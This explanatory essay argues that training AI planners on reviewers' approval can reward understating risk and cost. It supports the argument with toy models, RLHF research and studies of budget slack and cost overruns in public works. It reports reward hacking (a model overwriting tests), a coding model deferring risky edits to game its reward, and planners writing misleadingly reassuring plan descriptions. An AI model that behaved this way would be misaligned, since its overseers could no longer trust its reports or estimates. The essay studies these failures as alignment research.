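# Approval-based training as an incentive for AI planners to understate risk and cost

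## How a reviewer's approval becomes a training reward

In approval-based training, a person or another AI model judges an AI system's output, and training then makes the approved kind of output more likely. Developers train chatbots and coding assistants partly in this way, and the same method can train a system that writes plans. Such a system proposes a course of action and estimates what could go wrong and what resources the work will use. The judge often has little other information, and rewarding approval may favour estimates that are too low.

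### Planners, plan descriptions and reviewers

The planner is the AI system being trained, and it proposes a plan. The reviewer is the person or model that approves or rejects the plan based only on the plan description, which contains the plan's steps, the reasons for them, and the planner's estimates.

Suppose a company wants to move its records database to a new system and asks a planner how to do it. The planner writes a plan to copy the records across, run both systems side by side for a time, and switch over on a Sunday night. The plan also gives a stated risk and a stated cost, the planner's own estimates of what might go wrong and what the job will take. An engineering manager reads the plan and either approves the migration or turns it down.

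Suppose also that the migration's true risk is a 10% chance of a day's outage and its true cost is 400 engineer-hours. In practice nobody would have these figures. The planner may or may not have a fair idea of them, and the manager learns about them mostly from what the planner wrote.

A single system could both decide on the migration and carry it out. Eric Drexler made a case for splitting up the work in his open agency model, which he set out while at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. He contrasts it with the picture of AI as a unitary agent that has its own goals, forms plans that may be unreadable or secret, and acts on them. In an open agency, some models generate a range of proposals, other models and people compare and criticise them, discarding most of them, and others carry out the chosen one in small steps, within a schedule and a budget.

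Drexler favours separating roles partly for safety and partly because of how large organisations already work. Building a factory or developing a drug takes many skills over a long time, and he thinks the accountability such work needs is a reason not to combine planning, decision, execution, reporting and auditing in one opaque process. Separate roles and incremental steps also limit the damage from a failure in any one part. He says explicitly that a single very capable model could fill several or all of these roles. He also thinks people already use AI this way, for example when a system suggests an itinerary and then makes the bookings.

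The arrangement depends on plans that a reviewer can read. Drexler observes that a plan must at least make sense to the component that will execute it, and may, with some caveats, make sense to people too. He adds that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection". This is a reasonable rule, but it makes a plan's chances of approval depend on how well its description reads, and a description can read well without being accurate.

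### Approval gates and approval rewards

Drexler's account describes choosing among plans, but it leaves open the important question of whether the choice also trains the system that wrote them.

In an approval gate, the reviewer's verdict only decides whether the plan goes ahead. If a manager rejects a database migration, the database stays where it is and the planner doesn't change. An approval reward is a training reward that rises when the reviewer approves a plan or rates it highly, so the verdict also changes the planner.

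Researchers can learn a lot about what people approve without changing the system that makes the proposals. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) presents a small filter that estimates whether a programmer will accept a suggested piece of code, based on the programmer's habits, the project and the current state of the code. The filter runs before a suggestion appears. It controls only what the programmer sees and does not change the model that writes the suggestions.

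However, a gate can turn into a reward. A company that uses approval only as a gate still accumulates a record of approved and rejected plans, which is the kind of data people train models on. Once someone trains the next version of the planner on that record, the old verdicts become an approval reward, even if the managers who gave them thought they were only deciding about databases.

### Learning from scores

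In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a numerical score, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, but over many rounds it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and leave it off when the room is warm. Nobody has to tell it this rule, and it would have learned a different one if the points had rewarded something else.

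With a language model, the procedure samples several answers to a prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In the standard setup, as Lambert notes, the score applies to the whole answer rather than to its parts. A planner therefore gets one score for its steps, reasons and estimates together. If the manager approves the migration because the stated risk looked acceptable, the training procedure can't distinguish this from approval of a well-designed switchover.

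Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the score on people's judgements. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes RLHF as raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering that of unfavoured ones. In an influential early demonstration in 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between short clips of play. OpenAI used the method to train its 2022 model InstructGPT to follow instructions, and then applied it to ChatGPT.

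People are slow and expensive judges, so RLHF usually relies on a reward model: a second model trained to predict human ratings, which then stands in for the people as the source of reward. To build one, developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores until they fit the recorded choices under this formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

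P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. If the scores are equal, the reward model predicts that people will choose each answer half the time. If answer A scores 2 points higher, it predicts that they will choose A about 88% of the time. Lambert reports that OpenAI fitted InstructGPT's reward model on comparisons from 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser updates the language model a little at a time.

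The reward model scores an answer using only its text and what the model has learned from past choices. Optimising hard against an imperfect reward model tends to find answers that it scores wrongly, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The full objective is the average reward minus β times a measure of that drift, where a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the starting model.

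RLHF is now only one part of how developers train language models. For mathematics and much of programming, they also use rewards that a program can compute, for example by checking whether the final answer is right. When the manager has to decide on a migration plan, there is no known right answer to check it against, so the score has to come from somebody's judgement.

### Routes from verdict to training

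The most direct method uses the verdict itself as the reward, such as 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, from the reinforcement-learning software project RLinf, applies this method to code completion. A suggestion counts as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user makes some other edit or ten seconds pass without a Tab press. Training uses these signals directly, without a reward model.

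When training needs many thousands of scored examples, reviewers can't provide enough verdicts directly, so developers usually train a reward model on past verdicts. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta did this with the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users could leave on a chatbot's replies. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. The team assembled a million examples, a tenth of them loved replies, and trained a model to predict the probability that a reply would get a heart. They then used that prediction as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

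In live tests, the version with the largest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with none. Its tone also became more positive and bubbly. When the team optimized too hard for hearts, the model began signing off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model also tended to give appropriate refusals low scores, because users seldom leave a heart on a refusal. A model trained to predict approval learns to reward whatever leads people to approve, so it can score correct but unwelcome replies too low.

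Training can also use logs of what users did, even when nobody asked them for a rating. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, used records of senior software engineers working with a coding assistant. A judge model read each exchange and labelled the engineer's response as positive, negative or neutral. Accepting the result and moving on to a new requirement is implicit approval, while rewording the same request is implicit rejection of the last attempt. Of more than half a million labelled exchanges, excluding opening requests, 3.5% were positive and 20% negative. The judge separately recorded whether the engineer's complaint was fair, which is sensible because a user can reject work that followed the instructions correctly.

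The team then trained directly on the labelled stretches of text, making the positive ones more likely and the negative ones less likely. They chose not to use a reward model, arguing that it would compress varied human intentions into a fixed approximation that a stronger model would learn to exploit. On one internal benchmark of software tasks, the success rate rose from 14.8% with ordinary fine-tuning to 28.1% with this method. So user feedback can contain information about quality, at least where the users are experts who can see whether the code works.

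*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, turns users' responses to its Composer model into rewards and can release an updated version about every five hours. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and at one point the model began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Without a fix, Composer would have made far fewer edits. The developers caught the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

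Users of these systems judge chat replies and pieces of code, often ones whose faults show up within minutes. None of the systems has users approve a plan with a risk estimate attached, but the same training methods would apply to the migration plan with little change. The manager's click on "approve" could serve as the reward, help fit a reward model, or be logged for the next round of training.

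### Christiano's approval-directed agent

Building an AI around its overseer's approval began as a safety proposal. Christiano suggested it in 2014, three years before the Atari experiments, as an alternative to building machines that pursue goals. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes the idea in detail, using the example of an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

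Approval-directed agents were attractive because of how they would fail. A capable machine with a slightly wrong goal has reason to resist correction and hide the error, since correction would interfere with the goal. Christiano thought an approval-directed agent with a careless overseer would merely do sloppy work, and people would soon notice, unless Hugh approved of actions that concealed the mistake. Nobody would need to settle the right goal in advance either, because in an unforeseen situation the agent would do whatever Hugh most approved of at that point. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that considers taking its user's brain apart to find out what the user wants. The user would object, so the action rates badly and the agent doesn't take it.

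Christiano acknowledged that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions. He hoped to ease this limit by making Hugh's review hypothetical, so it could assume Hugh had many hours, powerful computers, assistants and even hindsight.

The form of the rating matters too. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive over a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, Arthur drives across, because that is most likely the best action. The scale doesn't reflect how bad a collapse would be. Christiano's remedy was for Hugh to penalise risky behaviour itself, and to penalise a wrong crossing much more than needless caution. An approve-or-reject verdict on a migration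 plan has the same shortcoming unless the reviewer has considered how bad an outage would be.

Christiano also saw that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he failed to understand them, and that an agent maximising his approval might find and take those actions. He suggested using approval to guide the agent's internal steps as well, so that it would never set out to exploit Hugh's errors. He was less comfortable with having the agent learn what Hugh approves of from labelled examples, and said he would not want to use that version where the stakes were high. An approval reward is closer to that version than to the ideal one, because the manager gives an actual verdict on the migration after reading a few pages that the planner wrote.

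## The argument for understatement, premise by premise

Christiano worried that an agent might find the actions Hugh rates highly by mistake. A planner's estimates leave plenty of room for such mistakes, because the planner writes them and the reviewer mostly has to take them as given. The argument that approval-based training pushes these estimates down has four premises:

1. Approval raises the planner's reward.
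2. A higher stated risk or stated cost lowers the chance of approval.
3. The reviewer cannot fully check the stated risk and stated cost.
4. Training can change the plan description without changing the plan.

If all four premises hold, descriptions that understate risk or cost earn more reward on average than accurate descriptions of the same plans, so training makes understatement more common.

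The argument needs every premise. If approval only decides whether a plan goes ahead and isn't used in training, the manager's preferences don't shape the planner. If the manager doesn't care about the stated risk, lowering it doesn't make approval more likely. If the manager could look up the true risk, they would reject any false figure. And if the planner could lower its stated risk only by designing a safer migration, the pressure to state a low risk would benefit the company.

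The conclusion is about which descriptions training reinforces, so it doesn't depend on whether the planner intends to mislead anyone.

### A model of the migration

A small model of the database example shows how the premises interact. Every number in it is invented.

The true risk of a day's outage is 0.10, and the planner understates it by u, so the stated risk is 0.10 − u. If nobody challenges the statement, the manager approves the plan with probability 0.6 + 4u. An honest description (u = 0) therefore has a 60% chance of approval, each percentage point taken off the stated risk adds four points to that chance, and a stated risk of zero (u = 0.10) makes approval certain. Approval earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0.

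The manager catches an understatement with probability ku, so larger ones are easier to catch. In that case the manager rejects the plan and the planner also pays a penalty L. The expected reward is:

R(u) = (1 − ku)(0.6 + 4u) − kuL

Multiplying this out gives:

R(u) = 0.6 + [4 − k(0.6 + L)]u − 4ku²

The term in square brackets determines whether a very small understatement pays. Taking one point off the stated risk adds four points to the chance of approval, but it also adds k points to the chance that the manager catches it. The planner then loses the 0.6 it would have earned on average by being honest, plus L. Honesty is optimal only if:

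k(0.6 + L) ≥ 4

When this fails, the best u is [4 − k(0.6 + L)] / 8k, or 0.10 if the formula gives something larger.

| k | L | Chance of catching a stated risk of zero | Best stated risk | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 0% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0 | 50% | 7.5% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 50% | 10% (honest) | 0.60 |

An honest planner has an expected reward of 0.60 in all three cases. With weak checking and no penalty, the planner does best by stating zero risk, which raises its expected reward by half. With k = 5, it still gains slightly by understating the risk by 2.5 points, which raises the reward from 0.60 to 0.6125. Adding a penalty of 0.2, a fifth of the reward for an approval, is just enough to make honesty optimal.

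Penalties can replace checking only if they are large. With k = 1, the penalty L would have to be 3.4, more than three times the value of an approval. With no penalty, k would have to reach about 6.7, and the manager would then catch a stated risk of zero two times out of three.

The model probably overstates the incentive to be honest. It assumes that the chance of detection rises in proportion to the understatement, so even a tiny understatement carries some chance of being caught. In practice, a manager might easily notice a claim of zero risk but be unable to tell 9% from 10%. Suppose the chance of detection is 50u² instead of 5u. The manager still catches a stated risk of zero half the time, but almost never catches small understatements. With the same penalty of 0.2, the best stated risk falls from 10% to about 6%. Under this rule, some understatement benefits the planner however large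 the penalty is, because a small enough understatement adds almost nothing to the expected penalty.

### The parameters in a real training run

The stated risk varies from one sampled description to the next, and training reinforces the figures that score well. Nobody chooses u, and the planner doesn't need to know that the true risk is 10%.

The 0.6 approval rate for honest descriptions happens to be close to a real one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding tool reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites another coding system whose engineers approved 82% of its plans. Neither figure separates rejections over risk from rejections over the approach, which are probably more common.

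Users of Anthropic's tool reject only 3% of its requests for permission to take individual actions, such as running a command. Understatement can raise a 97% approval rate by at most three points. Even if hiding the full ten points of risk gained all three, honesty would be optimal with no penalty beyond rejection, as long as the reviewer caught a claim of zero risk about 3% of the time. The pressure to understate is therefore weak where reviewers approve nearly everything, but their approval then provides little protection.

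The 4 in the model measures how strongly approval responds to the stated risk. Developers who use a reward model could estimate it directly by changing only the risk figure in a plan description and measuring how much the score changes.

The parameter k covers everything that might expose a false estimate, such as the reviewer's experience, a spot check or a second model that criticises the plan. L is whatever the planner loses beyond the approval. If training scores approval as 1 and rejection as 0, L is zero, and a planner that the reviewer catches in a false estimate scores no worse than one whose honest but unattractive plan is rejected.

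*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes the same gap in training on questions with known answers. When a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, guessing is never worse than declining to answer. Models trained with different penalties for wrong answers behaved differently, and each tended to do best when evaluated with a penalty like the one used in its training. This suggests that L can shape behaviour in practice, at least when answers can be checked during training.

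Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, worked out a similar balance for a real training run. They trained a small language model on programming problems with a loophole that let it pass by overwriting the tests. They simulated a detector that was right 90% of the time and penalised the model whenever the detector flagged it. Cheating had an expected reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt, even though honest attempts succeeded only about 35% of the time. Real detectors of similar accuracy worked less well, because the model learned what got past them. In the migration model, k would therefore fall during training.

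### Approval as a reward, and the limits of checking

The first premise holds by definition wherever developers use an approval reward, but approval is often only part of the total reward, as the predicted hearts were for Han and colleagues. Suppose approval makes up a fraction w of the reward and the rest doesn't depend on the stated risk. Honesty is then optimal only if k(0.6 + L/w) ≥ 4. When L is zero, this condition doesn't depend on w. Mixing in other rewards therefore weakens the incentive to understate but doesn't reverse it, unless one of those rewards penalises false estimates.

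The strength of the incentive still matters, because the usual penalty for drift or ordinary noise between verdicts could easily swamp a gain as small as the 0.0125 in the k = 5 example.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, give a more formal version of the first premise. Their method trains an agent one step at a time on an overseer's judgement of how useful each action will turn out to be. They prove that this removes the agent's incentive to set things up for higher rewards at later steps. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets now, for example by making a human rater think an action will turn out well. Letting the agent explain its action before the rating can make this kind of exploit more likely, they add, and a plan description is such an explanation.

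The third premise requires only that checking be incomplete, and for plans it usually is. Five of the ten software practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. One described a plan that had missed a network constraint recorded deep in another team's wiki, a problem nobody could have found by reading the plan more carefully.

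A probability is even harder to check. The manager cannot look up a 10% risk of an outage in any record, and one Sunday night without an outage would be about as likely if the true risk were 2%.

### Reviewers who reward candour

The second premise is easier to dispute. An experienced manager knows that every migration can go wrong and may trust a plan more for admitting it. If so, stating a higher risk could sometimes help a plan win approval.

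Some evidence supports this. Felder and colleagues built a tool, Waypoint, that makes a coding agent set out its assumptions, the evidence for each, the alternatives it rejected and anything it could not inspect. Sixteen people, most of them working developers, planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary planning mode of a commercial coding agent. On average, they rated their willingness to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes at 3.88 out of 5 for Waypoint plans and 3.38 for ordinary ones. They also felt better able to judge the plan's assumptions with Waypoint.

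In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), people compared plans for repairing harm that an agent had caused. The reasons they gave for preferring a plan included open communication with the people affected and more measures for dealing with other risks.

The Waypoint study doesn't isolate candour, because the tool also let people comment on parts of a plan, edit it and add tests that the work had to pass. A more serious problem for the objection is that after using Waypoint, participants were more willing to authorise the plan but scored no better on a short comprehension quiz. If a visible list of assumptions makes reviewers more willing to approve, training will favour such lists, and nothing so far requires them to include the important assumptions.

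The planner in the database example could warn that some users will have to log in again, that reports may run slowly on Monday morning and that the old server is short of disk space, and suggest a sensible remedy for each. It could then put the overall risk at 2% and leave out that nobody has ever restored the company's backup. The description would look frank, and each item in it would be true. A list of minor risks can itself win approval even when the stated overall risk is far below the true one.

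Candour may still change which stated risk training favours. Suppose the manager is suspicious of a stated risk of zero and most comfortable with about 3%, because earlier migration plans gave similar figures. A planner whose migration has a true risk of 10% then gains by understating it, while one with a true risk of 1% gains by overstating it. Training moves both towards the figure the manager expects. For risky plans, this still leads to understatement, though less extreme than the model predicts when k = 1.

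Rewarding candour encourages accurate estimates only if reviewers reward true and important admissions more than trivial ones. To do that, they must be able to tell the two apart, so the argument again depends on the third premise.

### Budget padding and the case for overstatement

The second premise also leaves out what happens after approval. In many organisations approval brings a budget, and whoever proposed the work benefits if the budget is larger than the work needs. That can give proposers a reason to overstate the cost.

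Accountants have studied this for decades. Antle and Eppen (1985), in *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting*, define organisational slack as the resources a firm allocates to a task beyond the minimum the task requires. In the model that Douthit and Stevens (2015) describe in *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals*, a subordinate and a superior both know what a project will bring in and how likely each possible cost is, but only the subordinate learns the actual cost. The subordinate proposes a budget, and the superior decides whether to fund it. If the project goes ahead, the subordinate keeps the difference between the budget and the actual cost. A purely self-interested subordinate therefore asks for the highest budget the superior will fund, whatever the work costs.

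Suppose the migration is worth 600 engineer-hours to the company and needs 400. A planner that could keep the spare hours would ask for just under 600, and the company would gain almost nothing from going ahead. The company can protect itself by announcing a cap. If it thinks the migration is equally likely to need any number of hours between 200 and 600, its best cap is 400. Each migration it funds then gets 400 hours, even if it needs only 250, and the company gains 200. But the company turns away half of all migrations, nearly all of which would have been worth doing.

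Antle and Eppen found the same trade-off in their more general model. The firm does best by setting a required rate of return above its cost of capital, rejecting some worthwhile projects to limit slack in the others. In later work on these models, Arya, Fellingham and colleagues (2000) contrast the view of slack as a gain for self-interested managers with the view that it can help a firm innovate. Batt (2025), in *Empirical Budgeting Research in Accounting Journals*, identifies slack as one of three main themes in 59 empirical studies published between 2003 and 2023.

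People in experiments are more honest than the basic theory predicts. Douthit and Stevens compared proposals that stated a project's cost as a fact with proposals that only suggested how to divide the profit. Participants padded their budgets less when they had to state the cost as a fact, even though the superior could reject the budget. The effect was strong when participants didn't know how their pay compared with the superior's, and only marginal when they did. So reluctance to make a false statement seems to restrain padding somewhat. A planner might have a similar reluctance from earlier training, but the reward in the budget model doesn't maintain it.

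AI planners could face the same incentive. One commenter on Drexler's open agency model objected that there would be "immense optimization pressure for getting a larger budget". A planner would be in the subordinate's position if spare computing time helped it with later tasks, or if its developers rewarded it for finishing under its estimate.

A second invented model shows when the direction changes. Leave checking aside, and let p be the padding in the stated cost, in hundreds of engineer-hours. The chance of approval is 0.6 − 0.1p. An approved plan earns 1 + gp, where g is the value to the planner of each spare hundred hours. The expected reward is:

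(0.6 − 0.1p)(1 + gp)

Padding the request raises the expected reward if g is above about 0.17 (0.6g > 0.1). At g = 0.25, the best choice is to ask for 500 hours instead of 400, which raises the expected reward from 0.60 to 0.625. If g is zero, any padding lowers the reward, and the planner does better by understating the hours needed.

When training uses only the reviewer's verdict, g is zero unless something else in the reward depends on the size of the budget. The second premise is most likely to hold for planners trained this way. It is less likely to hold for stated cost than for stated risk, because a planner can use spare hours but usually gains nothing from a reputation for danger. A planner could even overstate cost while understating risk, for example by asking for 500 hours and putting the risk of an outage at 2%.

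Training on comparisons can also push stated risks up for reasons unrelated to budgets. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with a language model that gave accurate probabilities for the outcomes of a simulated robot arm pushing a cube. A truthful judge picked whichever of two described outcomes was closer to what had happened, and the researchers trained the model on those choices using the Bradley–Terry formula. A description only has to be closer than its rival to win, so even an outcome that never happens can win fairly often. Training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the situation being predicted.

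Most of the possible outcomes were hazards, so the stated probability of a hazard rose, and a fixed safety threshold then rejected pushes that were safe. This did much less harm to decisions once the researchers removed physically impossible outcomes from the list. The experiment shows that a training method can bias risk estimates upwards even when the feedback is truthful, but it isn't direct evidence against the second premise, because no reviewer approved or rejected anything.

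### Safer plans or lower estimates

The fourth premise is that training can change a plan's description without changing the plan. But the approval reward also favours plans that really are cheaper and safer, and a real improvement has the advantage of giving the reviewer nothing false to catch.

In the migration model, an honest planner that redesigns the plan to cut the true risk from 10% to 5% earns 0.80. A planner that leaves the plan unchanged and states a 5% risk earns 0.76 when k = 1 and there is no penalty, so the reward is slightly higher for the real improvement. But a planner that makes the plan safer and then states zero risk earns 0.95.

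With stronger checking, making a plan safer can also remove the incentive to understate its risk. When k = 5 and there is no penalty, a planner gains by understating a true risk of 10%, but does best to report a true risk of 5% honestly. The safer plan has an 80% chance of approval when described honestly, so its planner has more to lose if the manager catches a false figure. Similarly, when Wong and colleagues included easier programming problems in training, the model cheated less, with or without a detector. Planners may therefore be most prone to understatement on difficult tasks, where an honest description of the best available plan looks unattractive.

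Training can only reinforce what the planner produces, so which change it makes first depends largely on which one the planner produces more often. The planner might write sixteen descriptions of the migration, and their risk figures could easily differ by several points just from variation in wording. Few of them, if any, might include a full rehearsal on a copy of the database. Training would then have many chances to reward a low figure and few to reward a rehearsal.

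If the rehearsal takes 80 engineer-hours, an honest planner also has to add them to the stated cost, which makes approval less likely. Writing a lower number adds nothing to the stated cost, and the planner can lower the risk and cost estimates at once. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues more generally that producing the surface features that score well is easier than improving the underlying reasoning, so training shifts towards producing those features.

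Theorists have studied when an evaluation can encourage real improvement in people who would otherwise game it. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) use the example of a student with limited time whose grade depends on a test and homework. Studying raises both scores, while cheating raises only the test score and copying answers raises only the homework score.

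Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each of two scores, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to one score and an hour of copying adds 3 to the other. To match an hour of study, the student would have to cheat for 40 minutes and copy for 40 minutes. The teacher can then weight the scores so that studying is the best choice, even though cheating or copying raises a single score faster. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the student could match an hour of study in 48 minutes. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in this case no grading scheme that rewards higher scores can make studying worthwhile.

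For the planner, the result suggests that approval favours real safety when it depends on several features that a sound plan improves together. A rehearsal might lower the true risk, give the manager a log of what went wrong and replace guessed timings with measured ones. A planner that only lowered its stated risk would have to fake the log and the timings separately. If the manager reads only the stated risk, the real improvement loses this advantage. The comparison is loose because the planner has no fixed supply of hours to divide. The closest equivalent is how readily training finds each change.

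*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, in which the choice depends on whether real improvement raises the chance of passing enough to justify its extra cost. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) shows why rewarding improvement is difficult, by proving that it requires solving a non-trivial problem of cause and effect. The manager would need to know which features of a plan make an outage less likely and which merely tend to appear in good plans.

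People seem to be poor at judging which plan will help them more, even when the plans are simple. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, gave 126 people step-by-step plans for solving maths and trivia questions. Participants said which of two plans they expected to help more, then worked through one chosen at random. The plan most people preferred was the more helpful one, judged by speed and accuracy, in 52% of maths questions and 56% of trivia questions. Guessing would give 50%. Six reward models did little better, at 51% to 60%.

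Surface features helped predict which plans people preferred. People liked plans with fewer steps and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. In maths, none of the measured features predicted which plan would help, though in trivia shorter plans were somewhat more useful. The plans included no estimates of risk or cost, and following one took at most three minutes. A manager deciding on a database migration would have more at stake and more reason to read carefully, but would also wait much longer to find out whether the plan worked.

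## Understatement told apart from error, selection and lying

Suppose the planner states that a migration will take 320 engineer-hours, the manager approves it, and the work takes 400. The overrun doesn't show why the stated figure was too low. Training on approval is one of several possible causes, which call for different remedies.

### Four sources of a low estimate

The simplest cause is honest optimism. The planner's best estimate is 320 hours, and it would give that figure to anyone who asked. It may have learned from far more plans than from accounts of how plans turned out, so it leaves too little time for problems.

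The low figure can also come from selection among noisy estimates. Here the planner's estimates are right on average, but the manager tends to approve the plans whose estimates happen to be low.

The four premises predict a learned slant, in which approval training has made low figures more common. The planner need not aim to mislead the manager or have any representation of what the manager believes.

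A planner is lying when it has a better estimate available, such as 400 hours, but states 320 because the lower figure is more likely to win approval.

These sources can combine. Training can teach an already optimistic planner to lower its estimates further, and selection widens the gap between estimates and outcomes whenever reviewers prefer plans with lower estimated costs and the estimates contain errors.

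### False numbers and other forms

A plan description can understate cost or risk in different ways. It can give a false number, such as 320 hours for a 400-hour job, which is the easiest form to check afterwards. It can omit a cost, such as the licence fees for running two systems side by side. It can also use soothing wording that gives the manager no false figure to object to, such as "a brief interruption is possible" for a 10% chance of a day's outage.

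The planner can also change the plan to move costs to places nobody asks about. Suppose the manager always asks about engineer-hours and never about other departments. A plan that skips converting the old reports might need only 330 engineer-hours, and its description could accurately say so. The finance department then spends 150 hours repairing its reports. The approval reward has changed the plan as well as the description, and the plan is worse. Cursor's Composer model did something similar when it put off risky edits by asking questions.

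Any of the four sources can produce any of these forms. For example, a planner might leave out the finance department's work because it never considered it or because it intended to deceive.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who selects the best-looking option based on uncertain estimates should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

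Take three plans for a smaller job, each with a true cost of 100 hours. The estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 20 hours. They might come out at 118, 103 and 81, and the manager would naturally choose the plan at 81. On average, the lowest of three such estimates is 0.85 standard deviations below the true value:

100 − 0.85 × 20 = 83

On average, the chosen plan therefore has a stated cost of about 83 hours and overruns by about 17 hours. No one has misreported anything, so an overrun alone does not prove that an incentive distorted the estimate.

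The gap grows with the number of candidates. If the manager chose from sixteen plans that would all take the same time, the lowest estimate would average about 65 hours. The gap shrinks when the plans differ in length, because the plan with the lowest estimate is then more likely to be the shortest. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulation gives the size of this effect. If the plans would actually take 100, 120 and 140 hours, the manager picks the shortest 73% of the time, and the chosen plan overruns by about 11 hours on average. Based on their original figures, the average overrun would have been about 4 hours.

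Selection also happens when the manager considers one plan at a time. Suppose every plan truly costs 100 hours and the manager approves only those with a stated cost below 100. The average stated cost of the approved plans will be about 84 hours. If the manager instead approves only those below 80, the average falls to about 70, so the overruns get larger.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, prove a general version of this result. If predictions contain noise and influence which projects are approved, the approved projects will turn out worse than predicted on average, and a stricter approval threshold widens the gap. Selecting on the predictions is still worthwhile, because the approved projects are better on average than projects chosen at random.

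Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate towards what is typical for such projects before comparing them. If similar jobs take 100 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and the errors in the estimates also have a standard deviation of 20, the manager should treat an estimate of 80 hours as 90. This works for random errors but doesn't remove a bias that affects every estimate.

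### Error or lie in public works

Researchers who study large construction projects have argued for decades about which of these sources explains low cost estimates. The best-known study, *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002), compares the actual costs of 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries with the estimates available when decision makers approved them. The projects were worth about $90 billion in total.

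Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects, and the average overrun was 28%. Rail projects overran by 45% on average, bridges and tunnels by 34% and roads by 20%. Estimates showed no sign of improvement over 70 years.

"Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects: Error or Lie?" considers technical, economic, psychological and political explanations for low cost estimates. It argues that honest technical mistakes would fall on both sides of the true cost and would shrink as forecasters gained experience. It also rejects optimism as the main cause, because it finds it implausible that a whole profession would go on deceiving itself for 70 years. It concludes that economic and political interests lead promoters to understate costs to get projects started. It calls this strategic misrepresentation, or lying, in the ordinary sense of making a statement intended to deceive.

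Some of their examples involve more than false numbers. Promoters may leave out safety or environmental work that the project will need, then add it later one piece at a time, a practice known as "salami tactics". The Channel tunnel company's 1987 prospectus for investors described the tunnelling techniques as well proven and suggested a 10% allowance for unforeseen costs. The tunnel cost twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe the prospectus estimate as a best possible outcome that investors could easily take for the expected one.

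The overruns alone can't establish intent. The most direct evidence came from interviews by the transport researcher Martin Wachs, in which American planners, engineers and economists told him they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered the cost estimates and raised the passenger forecasts for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. But Wachs's sample was small, and he acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. The 2002 study says it doesn't offer final proof that lying is the main cause.

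### The critics of the lying explanation

Eliasson and Fosgerau's result undermines the central statistical argument, because honest errors can look one-sided among selected projects. To see how large the effect might be, they took 461 road and rail investments that had competed for places in a Swedish national plan. They treated the published costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects that then looked best.

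Errors with a standard deviation of 30% produced average cost overruns of about 15%, and a standard deviation of 50% produced overruns of about 30%. Selection alone could plausibly account for an average like the one in the 2002 study. It could also explain why estimates didn't improve, if they stayed about as noisy. Eliasson and Fosgerau say they can refute Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and they accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception.

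Other critics, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), dispute the 2002 study's methods and conclusions in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, and emphasise changes in scope and the complexity of large projects. If the company decides halfway through the migration to move a second database as well, a good estimate of 400 hours will look wrong.

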